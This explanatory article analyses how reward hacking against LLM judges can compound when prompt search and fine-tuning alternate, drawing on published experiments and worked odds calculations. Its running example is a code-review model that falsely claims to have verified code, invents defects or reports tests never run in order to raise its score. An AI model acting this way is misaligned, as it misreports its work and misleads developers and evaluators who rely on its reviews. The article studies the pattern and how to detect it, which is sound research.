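# Compounding of metric exploits when prompt search and fine-tuning alternate

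## The training loop and what compounding would mean

Engineers can make a large language model (LLM) better at a particular job in two main ways. They can rewrite the prompt, which is the instructions and examples the model receives with each input, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some pipelines alternate the two. They search automatically for the prompt that scores best, train the model on its own high-scoring outputs, then search for a prompt again. Both steps optimise the same automatic score, which measures only part of the job. A way of scoring well without doing the job may therefore pass from the prompt into the weights, and the next search would start from a model already more likely to use it. People call this compounding, but the word covers several claims that need different evidence.

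### One round, step by step

For example, a model might write code reviews, reading a proposed change to a program and commenting on it. The intended task is to point out real defects and help the programmer fix them. Checking thousands of reviews by hand would cost too much, so a second LLM acts as judge. It uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as "points to a specific line", "explains the consequence", "proposes a fix" and "shows that the reviewer checked the code". The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. This score is the metric that both the prompt search and the selection of training data are meant to raise. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same form of reward for medical and science questions.

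A round starts with prompt search, which automatically revises a prompt's instructions or examples and keeps whatever scores best. In a simple version from *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the program collects the examples on which the current prompt failed, a language model writes new variants in response, and the program keeps the variant with the highest validation score. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) reduces a broad class of such methods to two operations, proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it, and neither operation depends on why a prompt scores well.

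Next the pipeline samples reviews under the winning prompt and accepts those that pass the metric, say with a score of 0.8 or more. The model then trains on these accepted outputs as though an expert had written them, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The designers have to decide whether to pair each review in the training data with the searched prompt or with the bare prompt, a plain "review this change" without anything the search added. Training with the bare prompt is a form of context distillation, in which the model learns to do under plain instructions what it previously did only under richer ones. Since the weights have changed, the old prompt may no longer be the best, so the search runs again. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) proposed this order of prompts, weights, prompts in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, and it is the default in the alternating optimiser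 of the programming library DSPy.

Suppose the judge ticks "shows that the reviewer checked the code" whenever a review says so. With four equally weighted criteria, a review that explains a real defect and proposes a fix but makes no such claim scores 0.75, and the pipeline discards it. With the line "I have verified every code path" added, it scores 1.0. A review that includes the line and describes an imaginary defect in the right format also scores 1.0. The line is an exploit, a way of producing outputs that raises the metric without doing the intended task better. *OPD Before RL* (2026) documents answers that claim correctness or compliance with the rubric and can score highly for it. In one of its runs, after 600 training steps, all eight answers to the same prompt earned full marks in 41.2% of cases. In those cases, a filter that accepts every answer with full marks can't select among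 them.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes how a prompt in such a pipeline can make an exploit more common, selection can then amplify it, and training on the selected outputs can make it persist in the weights. Wahi also cites a production system whose prompt search picked up vocabulary that its judge rewarded. The paper presents a theoretical framework and reports no new experiments on language models, so it does not estimate how often exploits compound in this way.

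### Why a rising metric proves nothing alone

The metric can rise because the reviews are better or because the model exploits the metric more. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of the intended task, one not used in optimisation or selection. For the code reviewer, engineers could plant known defects in a set of changes, then count how many the reviews find and how many of the reported defects are real. If the metric rises while those counts stay flat or fall, the model has found an exploit.

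Yang and colleagues recorded this pattern. They used reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that scored well, to train an 8-billion-parameter model against a fixed set of medical rubrics. Every 20 steps they graded its answers on a separate benchmark with two judges, the cheap one used in training and a stronger one from another model family. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training, reaching 72%.

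The stronger judge can be wrong too. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift that judge's whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rises. They concede that a judge whose errors change with the model could still mislead, so they also examined the answers and found repeated headers and placeholder lists with little content. The direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them because, as Wahi points out, a metric that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

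An evaluation can be more or less independent of the metric used in training. DSPy's alternating optimiser scores its candidates on held-out examples but with the same metric that guides the search, which can expose memorisation of the old examples but not errors the judge consistently misses. A stronger judge with the same rubric will catch the weaker judge's mistakes but miss whatever the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after a medical model was trained under a strong judge, frontier models given the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, while frontier models without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that in clinical consultation,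 coverage of the rubric rose five points while appropriateness fell twenty-eight, a loss visible only on criteria held out from training. Planted defects are the better check on a code reviewer because they depend on neither the judge nor the rubric.

These experiments show that scores on a fixed rubric can diverge from performance on the task. But they trained weights in one continuous phase, without pausing for prompt search, so they don't show what alternating the two would add.

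### Accumulation, acceleration and dependence

The most modest claim is that an exploit accumulates, meaning that its share of outputs grows from round to round. To show this, researchers need samples of reviews of the same code changes from before the first round and after each round, and a detector for the exploit that isn't part of the metric. They should sample under both the searched prompt and the bare prompt, because the share under the searched prompt reflects both the instructions and what the weights have absorbed, and the share under the bare prompt shows the effect of the weights alone.

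Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of count possible by planting the exploit themselves. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise, and kept a separate score without the bonus. At each training step they recorded the gap between the two scores and the feature's share among high-scoring answers. They dated the exploit's onset to the step where both crossed set thresholds. The exploit took hold in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the incidence of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Onset tended to come sooner where the feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. If that holds for code reviews, the exploits that spread first may be the hardest to notice,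 because the independent measure is still rising when they start.

Acceleration is the stronger claim that growth per round increases. An exploit share that goes from 2% to 6% to 10% grows steadily, while one that goes from 2% to 6% to 18% accelerates. Detecting acceleration requires at least three measurements, and repeated runs to distinguish it from noise. Each round must also use the same number of prompt trials, samples and training steps, or a longer third round will look like acceleration. The share cannot exceed 100%, so growth must eventually slow, and the claim should specify which rounds it covers.

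Mahmoud and colleagues come close to measuring this. Every 25 training iterations, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and computed the weighted fraction that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. Under a weak training judge, this fraction rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, then levelled off. False credit therefore made up a larger share of later gains than of earlier ones. This doesn't show that the exploit's share accelerated, because new credits may have become rare enough that the number of false ones did not rise. Under a strong training judge, the fraction stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend.

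A later exploit depends on an earlier one if it would not have appeared, or would not have raised the score, without the earlier one. Suppose fine-tuning in round one makes the code reviewer add a "Verification" section by default. In round two, the search finds that an instruction to fill the section with test results raises the score further, although nobody ran any tests. The sequence alone does not establish dependence, because the search might have found the second exploit anyway. Researchers would have to repeat round two from weights that never learned the first exploit, and compare how often the second exploit appears with and without the first across several runs. They could produce those weights by, for example, removing the offending reviews from the accepted outputs before fine-tuning.

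They could also run the old prompt on the new weights and the new prompt on the old weights. If the prompt and weights each work worse without the other, they have co-adapted, meaning they have become fitted to each other. Co-adaptation can happen without an exploit, so this comparison also needs the independent measure.

The available evidence on whether old exploits lead to new ones is indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made, and the proportions barely changed over training. This counts somewhat against a chain of novel exploits in their setting, though categories as broad as "the judge accepted part of a compound requirement" could hide one.

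### Drift and loss of variety

A model can also move away from its starting behaviour, which is drift, without exploiting anything. The usual measure is KL divergence. One takes outputs from the new model, computes for each the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new model than under the old one, and averages:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y) · ln( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and a value of zero means the two models behave identically. If the old reviewer opened 1% of its reviews with the line about verified code paths and the new one opens half of them that way, that change alone accounts for about 1.6 nats.

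KL divergence doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the metric overrates. A model that moves 0.280 nats from the start can lower the overrated output's probability from 1/3 to 0.15, while a model that moves only 0.013 nats can raise it to 0.40. So even if drift sped up over rounds, one would still have to check which outputs had gained probability.

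Entropy is one of two common measures of diversity collapse, the loss of variety over the rounds. It is the average unpredictability of the model's choices as it writes, and it is zero for a model that always continues in the same way. In the last 300 steps of the science runs by Yang and colleagues, entropy averaged 0.295 for the model trained on the full fixed rubric and 0.347 for a model whose training randomly left out some criteria at each step. The answers of the model trained on the full rubric had converged on templates. However, entropy also falls when a model becomes sure of the right answer.

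Comparing success in one attempt with success in many avoids part of that difficulty. Suppose one reviewer always finds the defect in half of the code changes and never in the rest, while another has an even chance on every change. Both succeed half the time in one attempt. With ten independent attempts per change, the first still finds the defect in only 50% of the changes, and the second finds it in 99.9%. When training raises one-attempt success while many-attempt success stalls or drops, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but has lost some of its range. Success here has to mean finding the planted defect, because the judge's score would also count the exploit as success. Model collapse is a broader failure in which a generative model degrades as it trains repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models, and a loop that trains on its own accepted outputs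 is clearly exposed to it.

### Fixed and revised metrics

The judge and rubric in this loop stay fixed across rounds, so an exploit that raised the score in round one still raises it in round four, and nothing in the loop removes it. Wahi calls this fixed-evaluator adaptation and distinguishes it from loops in which people or programs also revise the scorer. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains research assistants with evolving rubrics because static ones do not adapt as the model's behaviour changes, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also changes the rubric and model together. Results from such loops do not apply directly to this one, because each revision may stop the scorer from rewarding an exploit that emerged in the previous round.

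In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) revised their metric in each of four rounds by retraining the scorer on new preferences about the current model's outputs, with a larger model standing in for human raters. When they pooled all the preference data and restarted the model from its original weights each round, the gap between the scorer and the simulated raters narrowed, though it improved little after round three and a small gap remained after round four. Results were much worse when they continued from the previous round's weights. KL divergence from the original model built up, the model over-optimised again in round two, and its average rating from the simulated raters did not get above zero in rounds three and four. A loop that keeps fine-tuning the same weights against a fixed metric also carries its earlier mistakes forward, but its scorer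 is never corrected.

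## A worked model of exploit growth over rounds

How fast an uncorrected exploit spreads depends largely on how much more often it passes the metric than honest work does. Two calculations illustrate this with assumed numbers, not experimental results. They are mainly useful for showing which assumptions produce runaway growth.

### Odds that multiply each round

Suppose the code reviewer writes two kinds of review. Exploiting reviews claim falsely to have verified the code, and they pass the metric with probability a. Honest reviews make no such claim and pass with probability b. If a share s of the sampled reviews exploit, the accepted outputs contain exploiting and honest reviews in the proportion a·s to b·(1 − s). It is easier to follow the odds, s/(1 − s), which give the number of exploiting reviews per honest one. Filtering multiplies them by a constant:

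odds after = odds before × a/b

This is Bayes' rule. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the opposite case, in which a verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by its acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for incorrect ones.

To extend the model from one filtering step to many rounds, we also assume that fine-tuning reproduces exactly the mix of strategies among the accepted outputs, and that each round uses fresh inputs on which a and b stay the same. After t rounds, the exploit's odds have been multiplied by (a/b)^t. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.45, they double every round. An exploit that starts in 1% of reviews has odds of 1 to 99, and after ten rounds its odds are 1,024 to 99, a share of about 91%.

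Prompt search can speed up this growth. Suppose each search finds wording that triples the exploit's odds before sampling, and the pipeline then trains the model on the accepted reviews paired with the bare prompt. Training carries the tripling into the weights, and the next search triples the odds again. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6 per round, and the exploit's share under the bare prompt reaches about 93% after four rounds.

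| Round | Exploit share, selection only (odds × 2) | Exploit share, selection and prompt search (odds × 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 98.7% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 56.4% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 72.1% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 83.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 91.2% | over 99.9% |

The tripling repeats only because the weights absorb it, and experiments on context distillation are needed to show how fully they do. If the pipeline kept the searched prompt in the training data and later searches found nothing stronger, the tripling would apply only once, and the share under that prompt would be 33% after four rounds.

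Meanwhile the metric improves. In the selection-only case, the pass rate rises from 45% to 86% over ten rounds, although neither kind of review gets better.

Multiplying the odds by a constant factor each round always produces an S-shaped curve, so the share can appear to accelerate even though the loop does the same thing in every round. Here the share grows by 1 percentage point in the first round, 17 in the seventh and 7 in the tenth. The logarithm of the odds is a better test for acceleration, and it rises by 0.69 every round. If it rose faster in later rounds, something in the loop would have changed, such as the strength of the prompts or the quality of the exploit.

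The growth of an exploit depends on the training algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. In its equations, the log-odds of a bad answer change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two pass rates, divided by the standard deviation of the reward, where p is the bad answer's current probability. With the pass rates assumed above, the log-odds of an exploit found in half of the outputs grow about 27 times as fast as those of an exploit found in 1%. In this model, then, the log-odds of a rare exploit that outscores honest work grow very slowly at first, then faster until the exploit makes up roughly half of the outputs. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning that copies the accepted mix does not produce this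 acceleration.

In both models, an exploit spreads only if it passes more often than honest work. If an exploit passes 30% of the time and honest work passes 45%, the exploit's odds fall by a third each round. Rad and colleagues tested this boundary by corrupting the rewards while they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks. Validation accuracy rose when correct programs earned the reward more often than incorrect ones, and fell when incorrect programs earned it more often.

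### What stops the growth

The exploit stops spreading when honest reviews pass as often as exploiting ones. If b rises by 0.09 each round, from 0.45 to 0.90 over five rounds, the factor shrinks from 2 to 1 and the exploit levels off at about 6%.

Selection alone could cause this. Suppose half of the honest reviews are careful and pass with probability 0.9, while the other half are sloppy and never pass, so that b still averages 0.45. If the model can learn the difference, the first round removes the sloppy reviews. The exploit's share doubles to 2.0% and stays there, because the remaining honest reviews pass as often as the exploit does. The share therefore reaches the table's 91% only if honest reviews keep failing for reasons the model can't learn to avoid honestly. This would happen if the rubric gave credit for claiming verification but the reviewer couldn't run the code.

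*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a related formula for mathematical reasoning. If correct answers always pass, and a wrong answer passes with probability ε, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

where α is the model's probability of answering correctly. With ε = 0.1, the share is 29% for a model that is right 20% of the time and 2.4% for one that is right 80% of the time. A weak model therefore pollutes its own training data much more than a strong one does under the same filter.

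Some evidence from real training suggests that a leaky metric need not cause exploits to grow. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. The reward came from each task's original tests, about three per task, and some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang used about 105 extra tests per task to identify the rewarded programs that were probably wrong. Their share stayed flat over 400 training steps and did not grow when training continued to 800. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families, the share was flat in one and declined in the other.

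One possible explanation, inferred from the odds model, is that correct programs usually pass weak tests too, so a wrong program has little or no advantage over them and the factor is close to or below 1. Zhang describes the result as consistent with the selection of errors that the untrained models already made, and limits the claim to small models and short training. The extra tests were also imperfect. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the first model family confirmed only about 48% as wrong.

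A searched prompt can also lower the exploit's odds. Halving them each round cancels the doubling from the filter, and cutting them to a third each round brings the exploit below 0.02% after ten rounds. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt won't favor such a prompt unless it raises the pass rate in some other way. An instruction to quote the input that triggers the defect might do this, if it made honest reviews more convincing to the judge and empty claims harder to make.

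The exploit's growth also depends on new code changes. Suppose another round uses the same code changes, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same review, and the model has learned to reproduce exactly the reviews that passed. Every review then passes, so the filter discards nothing and the exploit's share stays at 2.0%.

If the judge's verdict varies at random, a second check on the same reviews can still shift the odds, but not necessarily by the same factor, because the outputs that survive the first check are disproportionately the ones likely to survive the next. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that when an output has to pass t independent checks, the odds change by the ratio of two averages, each taken over the t-th powers of the individual acceptance probabilities. For the careful and sloppy reviews above, this ratio is 2 after one check and still 2 after ten.

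### Repeated best-of-n selection

The odds model tracks one known exploit. The drift of the whole language model is easier to track under another selection rule, best-of-n, in which the model writes n reviews for each input and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring one.

Let F(x) be the probability that a review from the original model scores x or less. The best of n reviews scores x or less only if all n of them do, which has probability F(x)^n. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected reviews perfectly, the next round starts from this new distribution, and selecting the best of n again gives

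(F(x)^n)^n = F(x)^(n²)

After k rounds, the score distribution is F(x)^(n^k), the same as for a single best-of-n^k from the original model. If no two reviews have the same score, the reviews themselves also have the same distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states this identity and builds a training method on it, because repeating best-of-n with a small n avoids having to sample with a very large n.

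The KL divergence from the original model follows from the same distribution. Call a review's rank among the original model's outputs u, running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes a review of rank u more probable by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the selected reviews is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is in general only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the same one almost never appears twice among the samples.

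For n = 8, five rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-32,768 selection. The last two columns of the table use a curve for true quality, which is explained below.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | KL from the original model (nats) | d = √KL | True quality if α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 3 | best of 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 0.98 |
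| 4 | best of 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.88 |
| 5 | best of 32,768 | 9.40 | 3.07 | 0.72 |

The second round adds 1.97 nats of drift, and each later round adds about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Apart from the smaller first step, drift accumulates at a constant rate.

Perfect learning is a much stronger assumption than it may look. After five rounds the pipeline has sampled only 40 reviews per input, but in the calculation it produces a review that scores as high as the best of 32,768. A real model would have to infer what even higher-scoring reviews look like from the ones it has seen. It might generalise from what good reviews have in common, or from what the judge overrates.

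### From drift to lost quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what such drift costs in an early and influential experiment. A reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then selected answers with the smaller ones and tracked the larger one's score. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curve fitted the true reward relative to the starting model:

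R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks with further optimisation. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The five rounds in the table would stay within that range. But they drew all their best-of-n samples from an unchanged model, so they did not test the repeated retraining that the identity assumes.

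With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, true quality peaks at d = 2, between the second and third rounds. It falls by 0.01 in round three, 0.10 in round four and 0.16 in round five, and by round nine it is below its starting level. The drift per round is almost constant throughout, but an engineer who tracked only an independent measure would see losses grow each round and might wrongly conclude that the drift was speeding up.

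In the same experiments, reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), and used far more KL divergence to reach a given result. Without a penalty on drift, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so it accelerated while d, its square root, grew roughly steadily. Whether drift accelerates therefore depends on the measure and the algorithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic form also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

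Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into k phases and training a new reward model between them. Under simplifying assumptions, the final true reward rises by βd·ln k, and this gain depends on the new reward models.

The safe amount of drift also depends on how good the scorer is. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, whichever is smaller. The paper tested the dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. If the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data, each additional round of best-of-8 would need about eight times as many comparisons. This applies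 to trained reward models. Researchers would need a different measure of quality for a judge that follows a written rubric.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as methods such as best-of-n optimize a metric more strongly: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how true quality changes with the metric at the bottom and top of the metric's range. If better reviews generally score higher but the very highest scores go to reviews with false claims, quality rises and then falls. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a scorer that matched true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where the relation was reversed, and best-of-n produced this pattern.

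The curve can have more than one turning point even when the measure of true quality is bounded, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can't. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs between the 20th and 40th percentiles of the metric and between the 98th and 99th, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality is 0.21 for a single sample, 0.06 for the best of 5, 0.25 for the best of 70 and almost zero for the best of 1,000, so the curve falls, rises and falls again. The four shapes do cover cases where true quality changes direction at most once as the metric rises. A metric with several exploits at different score levels could produce more reversals, so a recovery after an early dip doesn't show that later rounds are safe.

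### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

The odds model can fail in the first round if the sample is small. If the pipeline samples 100 reviews and 1% of them exploit on average, there is about a 40% chance that no exploiting review enters the training data. With 10,000 samples, about 90 exploiting reviews would enter it. Two runs of the same small pipeline could therefore end very differently, and a single run in which an exploit takes over or dies out is weak evidence about the average.

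At the other extreme, selection cannot amplify a behaviour that has zero probability, which stays at zero in the equations of Rad and colleagues. Wahi points out that language models normally give every possible text some probability, so the practical limit is whether a behaviour turns up within the sampling budget. Prompt search may matter most for behaviours too rare to turn up otherwise. An exploit that occurs once in a million reviews will probably not appear in 10,000 samples, but a prompt that makes it a thousand times more common would yield about ten examples for the filter to accept. Training on those examples with the bare prompt could then establish a behaviour that selection alone would almost certainly have missed.

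The assumption that prompt search triples the odds of the exploit every round is also doubtful. When the exploit's share rises from 1.0% to 2.9%, the pass rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points. The sampling error on a validation set of 200 inputs is about 3.5 points, so the search could hardly detect the improvement. By the third round, tripling the odds takes the share from 27% to 52% and raises the pass rate by 11 points, which the search would probably detect. Prompt search might therefore favour the exploit more strongly as it becomes common, and growth in the log-odds would then accelerate even under rejection-sampling fine-tuning. But a prompt that explicitly asks for the exploit could have a large effect from the start.

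The pass rates may change too. Fine-tuning could make honest reviews better, or it could make false claims more convincing and raise a along with b. Fine-tuning may also spread the exploit to inputs where it did not appear in the training data. The two-strategy model leaves out this generalisation because it assumes that the fine-tuned model only copies the accepted mix.

Ties limit the best-of-n calculation. A rubric with four equally weighted criteria gives only five possible scores, so many of 32,768 sampled reviews must tie. Beirami and colleagues give the extreme case of two equally likely outputs, one that passes and one that fails, where the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats) however large n becomes. Once every sampled review has full marks, any further drift must come from something other than the metric, such as sampling noise, errors in fine-tuning or a new prompt.

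## BetterTogether: the first alternating optimiser

The odds model included the assumption that fine-tuning carries whatever prompt search finds into the weights. BetterTogether, the optimiser that Soylu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a training step meant to do this. They wanted to raise accuracy and measured only that, so their results can't show whether exploits grew. But they optimised prompts once and twice, weights once and twice, and the two in alternation, so their results show how repetition affected accuracy.

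### From traces to new weights

BetterTogether optimises programs that call a language model one or more times. A program that answers hard factual questions, for example, calls the model first to write a search query, then to write a second query after reading the first results, and finally to answer. Each call has its own prompt, though in these experiments all the calls share the same weights. The metric checks only the final answer.

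Prompt search starts by running the program on some of the training questions and recording the input and output of every call in a trace. It keeps the traces whose final answer passes the metric. It then randomly draws several small sets of worked examples from these traces, adds each set to the prompts, and measures the program's accuracy on other training questions. Soylu and colleagues tried six candidate sets, with up to three examples per call, and kept the best. The search selects examples but leaves the instructions unchanged.

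The fine-tuning phase runs the improved program on all the training questions, again keeps only the traces with correct final answers, and splits each trace into prompt-output pairs. It replaces the searched prompt in every pair with the bare prompt, which Soylu and colleagues call a vanilla prompt. It then pools the pairs from all the calls and trains on them with LoRA, a lightweight method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Prompt search then runs once more, on the fine-tuned model.

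Replacing the prompt makes this a form of context distillation, so the model is trained to adopt by default a habit that the worked examples induced. Suppose one of the code reviewer's three examples contained the line "I have verified every code path". The judge would accept more of the reviews that copied the line, and training would teach the model to write it without the example in its prompt. The second search would then collect its examples from a model that already writes the line. A later method, P²O, also trains without the searched prompt, while Fast-Slow Training leaves the model more dependent on its prompt.

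In the conference version of the paper by Soylu and colleagues, the second search starts from the original prompt, but in the preprint it starts from the prompt that the first search found. In the conference version, an exploit that carries over from the first round can therefore only have come through the weights, while in the preprint it may also have come through the examples in the first search's prompt.

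Because the metric checks only the final answer, faulty reasoning can enter the training data too. The appendix includes a trace in which Mistral-7B has to name the smallest North American deer subject to Foster's rule, a principle about the body size of island animals. The model writes in its first call that the rule estimates body weight from ear surface area, and in its last call that the rule refers to endangered deer in the Florida Keys. Both statements are false, but the final answer, Key deer, is correct, so a trace like this would pass the filter. In the odds model, such statements would not spread through selection alone, since they pass no more often than true ones. But the filter doesn't remove them, so the model trains on them as if they were correct.

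### Accuracy when phases repeat

Soylu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks. HotPotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia pages, GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and Iris involves identifying a flower's species from four measurements. They ran every sequence of phases three times with different random seeds and tested the results on 1,500 held-out examples for HotPotQA, 1,319 for GSM8K and 50 for Iris. The table gives average accuracy for the three settings most informative about repetition.

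| Sequence of phases | Mistral-7B on HotPotQA | Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3-8B on Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Prompts | 33.8% | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| Prompts, prompts | 33.8% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Weights | 22.9% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
| Weights, weights | 24.0% | 44.1% | 39.3% |
| Weights, prompts | 33.0% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| Prompts, weights | 36.3% | 77.6% | 44.0% |
| Prompts, weights, prompts | 37.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

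Some combination of prompt search and fine-tuning gave the best accuracy in seven of the nine model-task pairs, but no order was consistently best. Optimising prompts, then weights, then prompts again was best in three pairs.

Mistral-7B on HotPotQA is the clearest case of steady improvement. The first prompt search added 16.6 points, fine-tuning added 2.5 and the second search added 1.3. A second search without fine-tuning in between added nothing, so the later gains probably depended on the new weights. The final search left accuracy unchanged at 34.9% in one run and added 1.6 and 2.3 points in the other two. These results don't suggest that accuracy gains speed up, though a prompt phase and a weight phase are too different to treat as points on one curve.

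The worst result came from repeating fine-tuning without prompt search. Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% on GSM8K after one weight phase and 44.1% after two. All three runs collapsed, to 52.2%, 36.6% and 43.4%, so one unlucky seed doesn't explain the drop. Soylu and colleagues had results for two weight phases in eight settings, and this was the only collapse. The second phase raised average accuracy in six of the other seven settings and lowered it by 0.4 points in the remaining one.

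The paper does not explain the collapse. One possibility is a change of format, because the GSM8K metric reads only the last number on the first line of the response. It marks the paper's sample answer, "Isaiah can type 1200 more words than Micah in an hour", as correct. If the model had ended the sentence with "in 60 minutes", the metric would have read 60 and marked the same arithmetic wrong. However, the second phase trained only on outputs that this metric had accepted, which should have made answers the metric could read correctly more common. A harmful change of format would therefore have to be a side effect of training, not a result of the filter. The paper includes no outputs from the collapsed runs, so a loss of mathematical ability is also possible.

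The sampling settings may have made a small change in the model look large. Soylu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds between two candidate next words by ten. If training raised the probability of a bad choice from 45% to 55% at the ordinary temperature of 1, the probability at 0.1 would rise from 12% to 88%. The score could therefore fall suddenly even if the weights had drifted fairly little. An exploit's share of outputs could likewise jump from one round to the next, even if both rounds had changed the model by similar amounts.

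The sequence of prompts, weights and prompts reached 77.0%, but it has only one weight phase, and one weight phase was harmless on its own. The result therefore doesn't show that prompt search prevents this collapse. A fair test would add a second weight phase after the second prompt search, which Soylu and colleagues did not do.

### How much the weights absorbed

On Iris, fine-tuning undid most of the gains from prompt search. Llama-3-8B fell from 79.3% to 44.0%, and a second search brought it back to 79.3%. The exact match is a coincidence, since each of the 50 test flowers is worth two points and the three runs after the first search ranged from 62% to 96%. The fall is more reliable because it occurred in every run. The averages for the other two models also fell and recovered, from 57.3% to 30.7% to 52.7% for Mistral-7B and from 56.7% to 26.7% to 65.3% for Llama-2-7B.

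The interpretation of this result depends on which prompt the fine-tuned model received at test time, which the paper doesn't specify. If the model received the searched prompt, fine-tuning made it worse at using examples that had worked before. This failure of the old prompt on the new weights would be half of the evidence needed for co-adaptation. If the model received the bare prompt, the result only shows that the weights had not absorbed what the examples taught.

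The second reading seems more likely for Iris. The training set had 50 flowers, so with batches of eight and five passes over the data, fine-tuning made at most 35 small updates. So little training is more likely to have failed to transfer a skill than to have destroyed one. The score after fine-tuning was also close to the 48.0% that Llama-3-8B achieved with no optimisation.

If Soylu and colleagues also tested HotPotQA with the bare prompt, fine-tuning transferred essentially all of the prompt's gain to the weights. Mistral-7B would have scored 36.3% without examples after fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% with examples before it. When the model trained on outputs from the bare prompt, it scored 22.9%. HotPotQA also provided much more training data than Iris. If about a third of its 1,000 training questions passed the metric, three calls per question would have supplied roughly 1,000 pairs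 and 625 updates. The amount of training is only one possible reason for the contrast, since the tasks differ in other ways too. The worked model's factor of six per round requires transfer like that on HotPotQA. If transfer were as weak as it seems to have been on Iris, the prompt's contribution would stay mostly in the prompt, and growth under the bare prompt would depend on selection.

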